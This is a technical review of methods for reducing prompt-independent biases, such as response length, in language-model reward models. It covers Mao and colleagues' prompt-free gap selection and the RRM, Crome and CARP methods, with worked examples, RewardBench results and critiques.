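| Pair | Averaged label favours $y_1$ | $Z$ favours $y_1$, by the rule | $Z$ favours $y_1$, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
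| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last two columns give averages over prompts. In the alternative, $Z$ still favours $y_1$ half the time overall, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. The probability that $Z$ and $\tilde W$ are both 1 is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.8 + 0.3\times0.8 + 0.7\times0.2 + 0.3\times0.2}{4} = 0.25,$$

which is exactly what independence requires. Their mutual information is zero. The condition on $\tilde Z$ holds as well, because we can produce these averages by adjusting $g$ alone, and it holds for any $g$ that depends only on the responses. So the alternative satisfies every requirement and does just as well on the objective. Fixing the order of the responses wouldn't remove the problem, since the four rows could be two pairs, each listed in both orders: row 4 reverses row 1, and row 3 reverses row 2.

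The difference is clearest for a reward model that ignores the prompt. To produce the averages of 0.8 and 0.2, its gaps must be 1.39 for pairs 1 and 2 and −1.39 for pairs 3 and 4. The working rule correctly assigns the whole gap to $g$ and leaves $h=0$. The alternative sets $g$ to 0.54, 2.23, −2.23 and −0.54, which leaves gaps of 0.85 in either direction that it wrongly attributes to the prompt.

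The information-theoretic conditions allow this because they apply to the dataset as a whole. They require only that the per-pair averages of $Z$ have a mean of one half and are uncorrelated with those of $\tilde W$, so errors in some pairs can offset errors in others. A stronger condition, that $Z$ be independent of the pair of responses and not only of $\tilde W$, would prevent this because the average of $Z$ would have to be the same for every pair. Maximising the entropy would then make that average one half, and the working rule would be the only solution.

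This weakens the argument for the rule more than the rule itself. The requirement that neither response should be favoured on average after subtracting $g$ makes sense without mutual information, and for given weights it determines $g$ uniquely. But the rule relies on this requirement holding for each pair, and Mao and colleagues' starting objective doesn't imply that it does.

### Gaps that are not differences of scores

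The second theorem states that a prompt-free reward exists, meaning a score $c(y)$ for each response whose differences give the gaps. But its proof constructs only the gaps, one pair of responses at a time, and gaps constructed this way need not all be differences of a single score.

Suppose three responses A, B and C answer the same prompt, and the reward model gives them 6, 3 and 0. Under one borrowed prompt it gives them −2, −1 and 0. The gaps between A and B are 3 and −1, as in the worked example, so $g=2.52$ at $p=0.8$. The gaps between B and C are the same, so $g$ is too. If $g$ were a difference between scores, its value for A and C would be 2.52 + 2.52 = 5.04. But the gaps between A and C are 6 and −2, and solving for $g$ directly gives 5.49, so no set of three scores can reproduce all three values of $g$.

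The prompt-free gaps can even form a circle. Consider three equally likely prompts with these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

A beats B by 5 under two prompts and loses by 10 under the other. Because a large gap has only slightly more influence than a small one, the two wins outweigh the loss, and $g=3.9$ in favour of A. By the same arithmetic, B beats C by 3.9 and C beats A by 3.9. These preferences form a cycle, as majority votes among three candidates can for much the same reason. Averaging the rewards would give each response 5, so they would tie. Although averaging failed in the million-point example, it always produces consistent scores.

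This inconsistency causes no difficulty in an ordinary preference dataset, where each response appears in only one pair. A developer can score $y_1$ as $g/2$ and $y_2$ as $-g/2$, and no other pair will give either response a different score. The inconsistency matters if a response appears in several pairs, as it may when annotators rank more than two responses, or if someone wants to use the prompt-free part to rank the candidates in best-of-N.

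### If the parts do not add up

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as the main limitation of their method. Any gap can be split into a constant and a remainder, so the assumption lies in interpreting the constant as the response-only preference. A single $g$ for a pair implies that this preference adds the same amount to the gap under every prompt. But a reward model might reward length only in relevant answers, so that length multiplies the value of a good answer and adds little to a bad one. The influence of length would then vary with the prompt, and no constant $g$ could capture it.

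To see how badly this would hurt, they built an artificial reward in which the two parts multiply:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y)\times\frac{\text{length of } y}{\text{average length}}.$$

The factor $q$ represents how well the response suits the prompt. It is 1.0 for the better response in a pair and 0.1 for the worse one, or 0.5 for each if they are about equally good, with some random noise added. They applied this reward to prompts and responses distributed as in SHP, the Reddit dataset, and then ran their additive method. Most, but not all, pairs in which the chosen response was shorter received a lower prompt-free gap (chosen minus rejected) than the others, as expected when the reward favours length. They also repeated the test with a different version of $q$.

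A simple example shows why the method gets the direction of the length preference right but its size wrong. Suppose one response is twice the average length and the other is half the average, there is no noise, and the two are equally good under a borrowed prompt. If the annotator chose the long response, the gap is $2\times1.0 - 0.5\times0.1 = 1.95$ under the original prompt and 0.75 under the borrowed one. At $p=0.5$, this gives $g=1.35$. If the annotator chose the short response, the gaps are 0.3 and −0.75, and $g$ is about −0.23. The difference in length is the same in both cases, so a measure of the length preference alone would give equal and opposite values. Both values are too high because $g$ includes some of the reward for suiting the prompt.

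Mao and colleagues argue that the direction is fairly dependable even when the additive form is wrong. If a reward model strongly favours some feature of a response, the gap will be large under almost every prompt, so any weighted average of those gaps will be large too. They keep the original reward and use $g$ only to decide which pairs to train on next, based on how each pair's $g$ compares with that of other pairs, because they don't trust the sizes enough to use the prompt-related part as a corrected score.

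## Choosing training pairs by their prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to order training, starting with pairs that have a small gap and leaving those with a large gap until later. The finished reward model's score still includes its prompt-free part, so the method avoids the loss of reward for true answers in the Canberra example.

During training, $y_1$ is the chosen response and $y_2$ the rejected one, so the sign of the prompt-free gap $g$ shows whether the model's response-only preference agrees with the annotator's. At $g=3$, the model favours the chosen response by 3, and at $g=-3$ it favours the rejected response by the same amount. The stated aim is to keep $g$ close to zero in both directions, but the selection rule uses the signed value, so a pair with $g=-3$ counts as having a small gap and is used for training.

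### How the algorithm selects pairs

At each step, the algorithm draws pairs from the dataset and computes $g$ for each with the current reward model. It trains on the pairs whose $g$ is below a threshold and returns the others to the dataset. A fixed threshold would not work well because the typical size of $g$ changes a lot during training, even in a model with 1 billion parameters. The threshold therefore starts at 0 and adapts to the data.

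To update it, the algorithm sorts all the pairs it has drawn, including the deferred ones, into two clusters by their values of $g$. Suppose the values are −1, 0, 0, 1, 3 and 5. The best division puts the first four in one cluster, with a mean of 0, and the last two in another, with a mean of 4. The boundary is halfway between the means, at 2. A single batch gives a noisy boundary, so the algorithm moves the threshold $\tau$ only part of the way towards the new boundary $b$:

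$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\tau_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,b.$$

If the old threshold was 1.5 and $\alpha=0.9$, the new one is 1.55. Under either threshold, the algorithm trains on the first four pairs and defers the last two. The threshold takes about seven steps to move halfway to a new boundary at $\alpha=0.9$, and it takes about three at $\alpha=0.8$.

"Small" therefore means small compared with other recent pairs. The clustering always finds two groups, so it would separate values of 0 and 0.1 from 0.3 and 0.4 even though none of them indicates much bias. If the model had a strong response-only preference on every pair, the algorithm would still train on the less extreme group.

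A deferred pair can come up again later and may then be used in an update. Mao and colleagues keep these pairs because a pair that isn't useful now may become useful as the reward model changes. They limit how often pairs can return, since training could otherwise keep cycling through the same ones. Deferral takes computing time, because the algorithm has to compute $g$ before it can leave a pair out.

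### The argument for each kind of pair

A Bradley-Terry update raises the whole gap $g+h$, where $h$ is the prompt-related gap, but doesn't determine which of the two parts rises. The developer can't control this directly, so Mao and colleagues look for pairs on which a rise in either part would be welcome. The table gives their reasoning for the four combinations of $g$ and $h$, using made-up values. The push, $1-\sigma(g+h)$, is how strongly the pair affects the weights.

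| $g$ | $h$ | Example | Push | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | $g=-2$, $h=0$ | 0.88 | Train: a higher $h$ means better use of the prompt, and a higher $g$ undoes a bias |
| Small | Large | $g=-2$, $h=3$ | 0.27 | Train, for the same reasons |
| Large | Large | $g=3$, $h=3$ | 0.002 | Defer: the wide gap leaves almost nothing to learn |
| Large | Small | $g=3$, $h=-2$ | 0.27 | Defer: training would probably make the bias worse |

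The reason in the third row is correct, but because such a pair has almost no influence on the weights, deferring it makes hardly any difference. The fourth row matters more. With $g=3$, the push is only 0.05 when $h$ is zero, and it becomes substantial only when $h$ is clearly negative. A negative $h$ means that the prompt-related part of the score is higher for the wrong response, and training on the pair might correct that. Mao and colleagues expect $g$ to rise instead, because a network learns response-only features more easily. That is plausible, and it happened in the earlier made-up example with length and suitability, but they don't measure which part rises when they train on such pairs.

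Early in training, however, all the gaps are small, so every pair's gradient has close to half its maximum weight, and the threshold is still near 0. The algorithm then defers pairs from which the model could learn a good deal. The model also develops a preference for length at this stage, so the selection probably has much of its effect in these first steps.

Training on pairs with a negative $g$ is justified when the model's response-only preference is a bias, but sometimes that preference is sensible. If an annotator mistakenly marks a garbled answer as better than a fluent one, the model's preference for fluent text might give the pair a $g$ of −4. The algorithm then accepts the pair every time, and each update weakens the preference for fluent text. If the same two answers were labelled correctly, the pair would have a $g$ of 4 and the algorithm would defer it. The method thus gives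 priority to some kinds of labelling error. The harm would depend on how many such errors the dataset contains.

### A dataset that rewards length

Mao and colleagues planted a bias in two datasets drawn from SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences, and tested the method on them. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, ran each experiment with three random seeds, and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

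For the length-biased dataset, they took every SHP pair in which the chosen response was longer and added a quarter as many pairs in which it was shorter, which gives the 80% proportion used in the earlier example of a length rule. The results are average percentages over the three seeds:

| | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
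| Small prompt-free gaps first | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

They also plotted $g$ and $h$ for a sample of pairs at four points during training. With ordinary training, $h$ rose gradually, but $g$ rose much faster on pairs with a longer chosen response and fell on the others, so the model was learning to favour longer responses. With the new method, the pairs stayed clustered around $g=0$, and $h$ was mostly positive.

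The model whose only input is which response is longer shows why this should happen. Ordinary training on the 80% dataset gives the longer response an advantage of 1.39. The prompt-free gap is then 1.39 for 80% of pairs and −1.39 for the other 20%, so the boundary between the clusters is 0. The algorithm trains on the pairs in which the shorter response won, which shrinks the advantage. If the advantage becomes negative, the signs of the gaps reverse and the algorithm trains on the pairs in which the longer response won. The advantage therefore stays close to zero, although 80% of the labels favour the longer response. In a real model, the gaps overlap more and the smoothed threshold lags behind, so the correction will be rougher. Still, the algorithm can make this correction without anyone identifying length as the problem.

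The average rose by 5.2 points, and its standard deviation across seeds was about 1 point for both methods, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell what the model learned. Ordinary training produced a reward model that did no better than guessing on average, and both models scored below 50% on chat-hard and safety, so they usually preferred the wrong response there. The rise on safety from 36.4% to 45.1% could come just from weakening a harmful preference, without the model getting any better at judging whether a response is safe.

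The chat result is more convincing, because accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.8% and both figures are far above guessing. But a model may rank many easy chat pairs correctly by the general quality of the responses. Chat-hard is a better test of whether the model uses the prompt, since Lambert and colleagues filled it with trick questions and with responses to subtly different instructions. Accuracy there rose by only 1.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method reduces a planted length bias, but weak evidence that it causes the model to make better use of the prompt.

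The experiments also lack a comparison with training on a dataset balanced by length. A developer who knew about the bias could build one, as Singhal and colleagues did. The comparison would show how much of the possible improvement the method achieves without the developer having to know about the bias.

### A dataset in which an instruction reverses the label

For the second dataset, Mao and colleagues kept the original SHP pairs and added an altered copy of each one. In each copy, they swapped the labels and added a sentence to the prompt. This sentence asked for a response that is as short as possible if the originally chosen response was the longer one, and as long as possible otherwise. Each pair of responses therefore appears twice, and the prompt determines which response is preferred.

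Ordinary preference datasets lack such reversals, and a model that ignores the prompt gets exactly half of these pairs right, as on RMGAP. One might expect a method for increasing the use of the prompt to benefit from these pairs, but the results look quite different:

| | Chat | Chat-hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, all pairs | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
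| Small prompt-free gaps first, all pairs | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary training, original pairs only | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

(The four group scores in the middle row average 51.3, not 51.6, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

The added pairs made ordinary training worse by 5.6 points. A likely reason is that the chosen response in every added pair is the one that Reddit users had liked less. If a small model only partly learns to follow the length instruction where there is one and judge quality elsewhere, it receives contradictory evidence about quality, because the worse answer is the chosen one in half of the pairs.

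The method recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, and its score is within the noise of training on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues explain that it favours the original pairs, which are harder to learn than the added ones. So it succeeds here by partly setting aside the examples in which the prompt decides the label. This helps accuracy on RewardBench, but it is odd for a method meant to make the model learn more from the prompt. It also fits poorly with the definition of $g$. The preference in an added pair comes from the instruction, so most of the gap should count as prompt-related, and the method should not defer the pair.

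The weight $p$ on a pair's own prompt can explain this. Suppose the model has learned to follow length instructions, with a gap of 3 in favour of whichever response fits, but has no preference when the prompt doesn't mention length. Consider an added pair whose prompt asks for the shortest response. Among the borrowed prompts, half contain no length instruction, a quarter ask for a long response and a quarter ask for a short one. The average gap over the borrowed prompts is zero, so the true prompt-free preference is zero.

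But the rule also includes the pair's own prompt, where the gap is 3. With $p=0.5$, solving for $g$ gives 1.9. The original version of the pair has a gap of 0 under its own prompt, so its $g$ is 0. The algorithm defers the added pair and trains on the original because the model has already learned the added pair, not because the preference is independent of the prompt. At $p=0.1$, the added pair's $g$ falls to 0.33. This is still higher than the original's, so the clustering could separate the two groups if there were little noise.

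RewardBench also doesn't measure what the model lost by this. Nobody tested whether the reward models still preferred a short response when the prompt asked for one. Ordinary training on all the pairs may have produced a model that is better at judging whether responses follow length instructions but scores worse on the benchmark. Training on contrasting prompts helped in Shen and colleagues' experiment, so the added pairs probably taught the model some of this.

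### Is it only training on hard examples?

The second experiment suggests a simpler explanation of how the method works. When $p$ is close to 1, $g$ is almost the whole reward gap, so choosing pairs with a small $g$ means choosing pairs that the model currently gets wrong or barely gets right. Machine learning researchers have long done this under names such as hard-example mining, and it doesn't require splitting the reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts. Mao and colleagues describe selecting pairs by the whole gap before they introduce their own rule, and note that similar methods exist for training language models.

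Both accounts predict the result on the length-biased data. Pairs with a shorter chosen response are hard for a model that has learned to favour length, and they have both a small $g$ and a small whole gap. In the earlier example with length and suitability, sorting by either the length part or the whole gap would put the exceptions first.

The two rules disagree in two situations. When $g$ is small and $h$ is large, as with $g=0$ and $h=4$, the prompt-free rule trains on the pair and the whole-gap rule leaves it out, but this hardly matters because the push on such a pair is only 0.02. The disagreement matters when $g$ is large and $h$ is strongly negative. With $g=3$ and $h=-3$, the whole gap is 0 and the push is 0.5, so a developer who selects hard examples would train on this pair, but the prompt-free rule defers it. To show that the decomposition helps, an experiment would have to show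 that deferring such pairs is beneficial.

Such pairs may not occur in the calculation. At $p=0.9$, $h$ can't be further from zero than 0.22 under a pair's own prompt, so the two rules would agree on nearly every pair. The value of $p$ that Mao and colleagues used is unknown, but it may have been lower in the length experiment, because their plots show $h$ growing during training, and a value of $p$ very close to 1 would have kept it near zero. That counts against the extreme version of the hard-example account. A milder version still applies at lower values of $p$, since $g$ is a weighted average that always includes the gap under the pair's own prompt, so pairs with a small whole gap will tend to have a small $g$ too.

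There is also evidence that selecting hard pairs does not help in itself. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train policies on 5,000 easy pairs, whose two responses differed widely in score, or 5,000 hard pairs, whose scores were close. The policies trained on easy pairs won more often on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answers to general instructions. Training on the hard pairs was also slower and separated chosen from rejected responses less well. If the same held for reward models, hard-example selection alone would be a poor explanation of the gains.

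The comparison is loose, though. That experiment sorted the pairs once, by the difference between the responses' scores, and many pairs with a small difference may have two equally good responses. Mao and colleagues' algorithm recalculates $g$ as the model learns, so it also selects clear cases that the model gets wrong because of a bias. On the length-biased data, these are the pairs that correct the bias.

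The published ablation doesn't settle the matter. In an ablation, researchers change or remove one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Mao and colleagues varied the clustering technique and the smoothing weight, using a larger model with 8 billion parameters and the SHP data:

| Clustering | $\alpha$ | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Otsu's method | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Otsu's method | 0.8 | 0.70 |
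| K-means | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| K-means | 0.8 | 0.71 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to these choices, partly because a deferred pair can still contribute later. The test of the clustering technique is not very demanding. Otsu's method chooses the cut that makes the values within each group as similar as possible, and k-means with two groups minimises the same quantity when there is only one number per pair, so their boundaries should usually be close. Mao and colleagues also used the best-performing settings for their main results, which could slightly inflate them, but with a range of 0.02 the effect would be small.

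None of the four versions tests selecting pairs by the ordinary reward gap, deferring pairs at random, or changing $p$. Random deferral would show whether training on fewer pairs at each step helps by itself. The most informative test would replace $g$ with the ordinary reward gap and keep the clustering, the threshold and the limited returns. It would take less compute than the method itself, because the reward model would not have to score each response under borrowed prompts. If accuracy stayed the same, the decomposition would be unnecessary for choosing pairs.

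A related experiment shows that the comparison is practical. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures each pair's difficulty with a separate policy already trained with direct preference optimisation. It then trains a 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model on a selected 10% of the data and tests it on RewardBench. The difficulty scores are fixed before the reward model's training begins, so the method can't replace a whole-gap version of Mao and colleagues' algorithm, which changes its selection as the reward model learns. The method could serve as a second baseline, to separate the benefit of choosing difficult pairs from that of choosing pairs the reward model still gets wrong.

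## Causal accounts: artefacts that do not depend on the prompt

Mao and colleagues measure the prompt-free gap from a reward model's own scores and do not change the training pairs. Other researchers start with an assumption about what causes a preference label, then add training pairs or change the loss so that the reward model fits that assumption. They express the assumption as a causal graph, in which an arrow from $A$ to $C$ means that changing $A$ can change $C$.

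### A label with two causes

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), give the label two causes. The contextual signal $S$ measures how much better one response serves the prompt than the other, so it depends on the prompt $X$ and on both responses, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. The artefact $A$ depends on the responses alone and covers such things as length, bold type and stock phrases. The label $C$ depends on nothing else:

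$$P(C \mid X, Y_1, Y_2) = P(C \mid S, A).$$

In the earlier notation, $S$ corresponds roughly to the difference in the interaction $i(x,y)$ and $A$ to the difference in $c(y)$. Liu and colleagues want a reward model that behaves as if there were no arrow from $A$ to $C$.

They prove that ordinary training data cannot always show whether the arrow exists. Suppose the log-odds of preferring $Y_1$ are exactly $S$, and that $A$ happens to equal $S$ in every training pair. Then $S$, $A$ and $(S+A)/2$ all predict the labels equally well. On a new pair with $S=1$ and $A=-3$, they give log-odds of 1, −3 and −1, so the last two pick the wrong response.

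If no arrow runs from the artefact to the label, the artefact carries no information about the label once the contextual signal is known ($A \perp C \mid S$). For example, among pairs whose responses suit their prompts equally well, the longer response should win half the time. Liu and colleagues also use a second condition, $A \perp C \mid (Y_1,Y_2)$, but it rules out little. If the two responses determine the artefact, it cannot vary once they are given, so the condition holds with or without the arrow.

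Two later methods define the unwanted part differently. For Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), it is the attributes that do not determine quality. For CARP, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), it is the features of the response that do not come from the intent behind the prompt.

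| Method | Unwanted part | Assumed independence |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Whatever the responses fix by themselves | Of the label, given the contextual signal |
| Crome | Whatever does not determine quality | Of the true reward, given the prompt and the attributes that do determine quality |
| CARP | Whatever in a response does not come from the prompt's intent | Of the prompt and its intent |

The definitions give different results in real cases. RRM treats fluency as an artefact because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but Crome can count it as a cause of quality. CARP's assumption fails for length in most datasets, since requests for essays get longer responses than requests for the date of an event.

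### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM keeps the original preference pairs and adds new ones made from the same texts. The program shuffles the dataset twice, so that each example is matched with two others. That gives six responses, two written for the example's own prompt and four borrowed. Six responses form 15 pairs, and a simple rule labels each of them under the example's own prompt:

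- The one pair in which both responses belong to the prompt keeps its original label.
- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed. The one that belongs wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

In the original data, a chosen response appears in one comparison and wins it. In the enlarged data, it wins five comparisons, one against its original rejected response and four against responses taken from other examples. It also loses four when it is used in other examples, and there are some ties. A rejected response wins four and loses five. If a stock phrase occurs only in chosen responses, it used to be on the winning side every time, and now it is on the winning side in five of every nine comparisons, excluding ties.

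The same arithmetic applies to the earlier length rule, which used only which response was longer and learned an advantage of 1.39 from data where the longer response won 80% of pairs. In the borrowed pairs, the longer response wins half the time, because every kind of response is equally likely to be the owner or the borrower. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer response now wins $(0.8 + 4 + 3)/15 = 52\%$ of the time. The length rule's best advantage drops to $\log(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$.

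Most added pairs teach a model little, because a response borrowed from another prompt is usually easy to recognise as irrelevant. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on a random half of the added pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, where a tie counts as 0.5. This increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter probably strengthens the correction, because the pairs it keeps include those where the ordinary model scored a borrowed response too highly. In the original data, the chosen response was the longer one in around 60% of pairs. In the enlarged data, chosen and rejected responses were much closer in length, and the chosen ones were slightly shorter on average.

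### What balancing the data leaves open

Liu and colleagues claim that training on the enlarged data removes the arrow from $A$ to $C$. In their proof, they point out that the added labels are inconsistent with such an arrow. But the enlarged data still contains the original pairs with their original labels, and if the annotators liked length for its own sake, those labels still reflect that preference.

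A reward model can also fit all the pairs RRM adds and still rely on the artefact. The hypothetical Model D from the discussion of borrowed prompts ranks on-topic answers by length alone and gives every off-topic response the same very low score. It therefore prefers the response that belongs to the prompt and ties any two borrowed ones, as RRM's labels require. It still scores 80% on the original pairs. In best-of-N, where every candidate is on topic, it would return the longest one.

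Liu and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether real networks learn this conditional rule. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of chosen responses, then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data. Next they sampled $N$ = 8 or 64 responses per prompt from a language model, inserted the phrase into each with probability $p$, from 5% to 50%, and selected the response that each reward model scored highest. If the phrase had no effect on a model's scores, the selected response would contain it with probability $p$. If the model always scored responses with the phrase above those without it, that probability would be $1-(1-p)^N$, which is already 96% for $p=0.05$ and $N=64$.

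The RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. A similar test with bold type and emoji gave the same result. All the candidates were on topic, so the borrowed pairs must have weakened the preference in general, not only for off-topic text. Apparently, networks learn to reduce the weight on a phrase everywhere more easily than they learn to make it depend on relevance. However, Liu and colleagues report these results only as plots, and a fixed phrase is much easier to isolate than length or tone. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by another group, describes comparing a prompt's responses with random ones from other prompts as "an approach we find to be effective".

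The added pairs are also artificial. A rule supplies their labels, and no annotator has checked them. Such pairs never come up in use, since no policy answers a question on one topic with an essay on an unrelated one. Recent reward models almost always recognise a borrowed prompt but still rank on-topic answers poorly, so more training to detect the wrong topic may not fix this. Mao and colleagues also score responses under borrowed prompts, but use the scores only to choose among real pairs.

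The rule can also be wrong about safety, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. In four of the eight added wins, the winning response is one that annotators rejected. If they rejected it because it explained how to hurt someone, the reward model learns to prefer it to a harmless answer from another example. When a safe and an unsafe response are both borrowed, the rule treats them as equal, although most people would prefer the safe one under any prompt. This happens because the rule treats everything prompt-independent as an artefact. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering the added pairs with a separate safety model, or checking them with a language model that follows written rules, but leave both to future work.

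### Editing one quality at a time

Crome is designed to separate good features from bad ones within on-topic answers, which RRM's borrowed responses cannot do. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the prompt and a few causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance. They treat all other attributes as spurious, including possibly many that nobody has identified. They also assume that causal attributes would affect reward in the same way with new annotators or a new answer-writing model, while the correlations between spurious attributes and reward might change.

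A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists five causal attributes, then edits answers to change one attribute at a time. It improves a rejected answer or damages a chosen one, and each edit is meant to leave everything else unchanged. The reward model should score an improved answer above its original and a damaged answer below it. If an edit adds a factual error to a fluent, well-formatted answer, the resulting pair differs in accuracy but hardly at all in style, so the reward model can fit the label only by using accuracy.

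Edits are rarely that clean. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model could then learn from the length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore add pairs that should be ties. They take two answers to the same question, original or edited, and attach an unrelated question. For a tied pair with gap $\Delta r$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta r)+\log\sigma(-\Delta r)\right],$$

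which is lowest at $\Delta r=0$. It pushes the gap back towards zero with strength $|\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac12|$, or 0.45 when the gap is 3. (The printed training objective has an extra minus sign that would drive tied answers apart, evidently a slip.)

These ties have the same weakness as RRM's. Srivastava and colleagues explain that if a reward model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties train it to reward them only when the content is relevant to the question. Model D behaves this way, and the preference for bullet points could remain for on-topic answers.

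Another variant used ties that stay on topic. A language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one in its causal attributes while keeping its original style, and the rewrite and the chosen answer counted as equal. This addresses the weakness directly, because training then penalises a reward model that still favours a style among relevant answers. But the rewrites did not match the chosen answers perfectly, so in some tied pairs one answer was probably better. Every kind of tie improved on training with the causal edits alone. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, and the on-topic rewrites did best on reWordBench, which applies edits such as paraphrases and typing errors to RewardBench items.

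The main results for 9-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward models trained on UltraFeedback are below, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| | Held-back UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Chat-hard only | Safety only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6 | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 69.8 |

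The three methods perform almost equally on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the training source, with Crome slightly the worst. They differ more on other data, as one would expect if ordinary training had learned patterns specific to UltraFeedback. Crome's largest gain is on safety, where RRM's rule for borrowed responses is most doubtful, but it does worse than RRM on chat-hard.

Some of the gain may come from Gemini rather than the causal design. The edits contain Gemini's judgement about what makes an answer better, which the other two methods didn't have access to. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, using a version of the reward model that reads both answers and picks one. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Crome still led, so the method doesn't depend entirely on a strong editor. A fairer baseline would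 train on the same number of ordinary pairs written and labelled by Gemini.

The conference abstract of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the attributes more carefully, as ones that are causally relevant or that "the oracle deems to be". If the editing model treats longer answers as more thorough, a preference for length can enter the training data as a causal attribute.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of the method. It assumes that attributes are either present or absent, that the true reward is a simple polynomial in the causal ones, and that each edit flips exactly one causal attribute. The error in the learned reward then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so many unknown biases would do little harm. But the theorem also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one,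 and the method includes ties because real edits do change spurious attributes.

### Rebuilding the prompt from the response

RRM and Crome change the training pairs, whereas CARP scores how well each response reflects its prompt and uses that score in the loss. The idea is that a response which answers a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. Padding and flattery don't help with this, because they could accompany any answer.

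Lu and colleagues write the internal vector that a language model computes for a response as a sum, $f(w)+g(z)$, where $w$ is the intent behind the prompt and $z$ is the artefact. They pass this vector through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses it as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, and keep the 192 strongest. Call the result $u$, and let $e_x$ be the language model's internal vector for the prompt. A linear decoder with weights $L$ and offset $b$ learns to predict $e_x$ from $u$ by minimising the average squared error. The score of a response is the error that remains:

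$$s(x,y) = \lVert \hat L u + \hat b - e_x \rVert^2.$$

Lu and colleagues call this the semantic alignment score, although a lower value means better alignment.

The decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The four responses should share whatever the prompt asked for and differ in style, so style should do little to help the decoder predict the same prompt from all four.

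During reward model training, the decoder stays fixed and its score shifts the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\Delta r + k\left[s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\right]\right).$$

When $\Delta r=0$ and the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is −1 and the pair's gradient is weighted by 0.73 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen response has the higher error, the term is +1 and the weight is 0.27. The reward model therefore learns more from pairs in which the annotator and the decoder agree.

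The published settings make the effect far stronger than this. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000. Lu and colleagues treat differences above 0.005 as extreme, so an ordinary difference might be 0.001, which shifts the gap by 64. The push is then practically 1 when the chosen response has the lower error and practically 0 when it has the higher one. Unless the code rescales the errors, the score effectively includes or excludes each pair. The score appears to be used only in the second of two passes through the data, so every pair would still have had its normal influence in the first.

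Lu and colleagues also show what the loss would lead to if training ran to completion with an unrestricted model. Writing $f(x,y)=r(x,y)+k\,s(x,y)$ turns the new loss into the ordinary one for $f$. The best $f$ is therefore the ordinary reward, and

$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y) = r_{\text{ordinary}}(x,y) - k\,s(x,y).$$

With $k$ at 64,000, the last term would be much larger than the others, and the reward model would rank responses almost entirely by reconstruction error. The trained models don't do this, since they are more accurate on RewardBench than models trained the ordinary way, and the error alone doesn't predict which response people prefer. The formula therefore shows the direction in which the loss pushes the model, but it doesn't predict the result of training.

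### What the theory promises

Two theorems support the claim that the score reflects intent rather than artefacts. The first is that, with enough prompts and responses, the decoder's weights come close to those of an ideal decoder that uses only the part of the response due to intent. The second is that the decoder's prediction for a new response is close to the ideal prediction.

Both assume that artefacts are independent of the prompt and its intent, so that they average out over many responses. The proofs also require that artefacts are rarely extreme and that the features expressing the intent stand out clearly from the rest. If those features don't stand out, an artefact can change which features are selected, and the bound gets looser as this becomes more likely.

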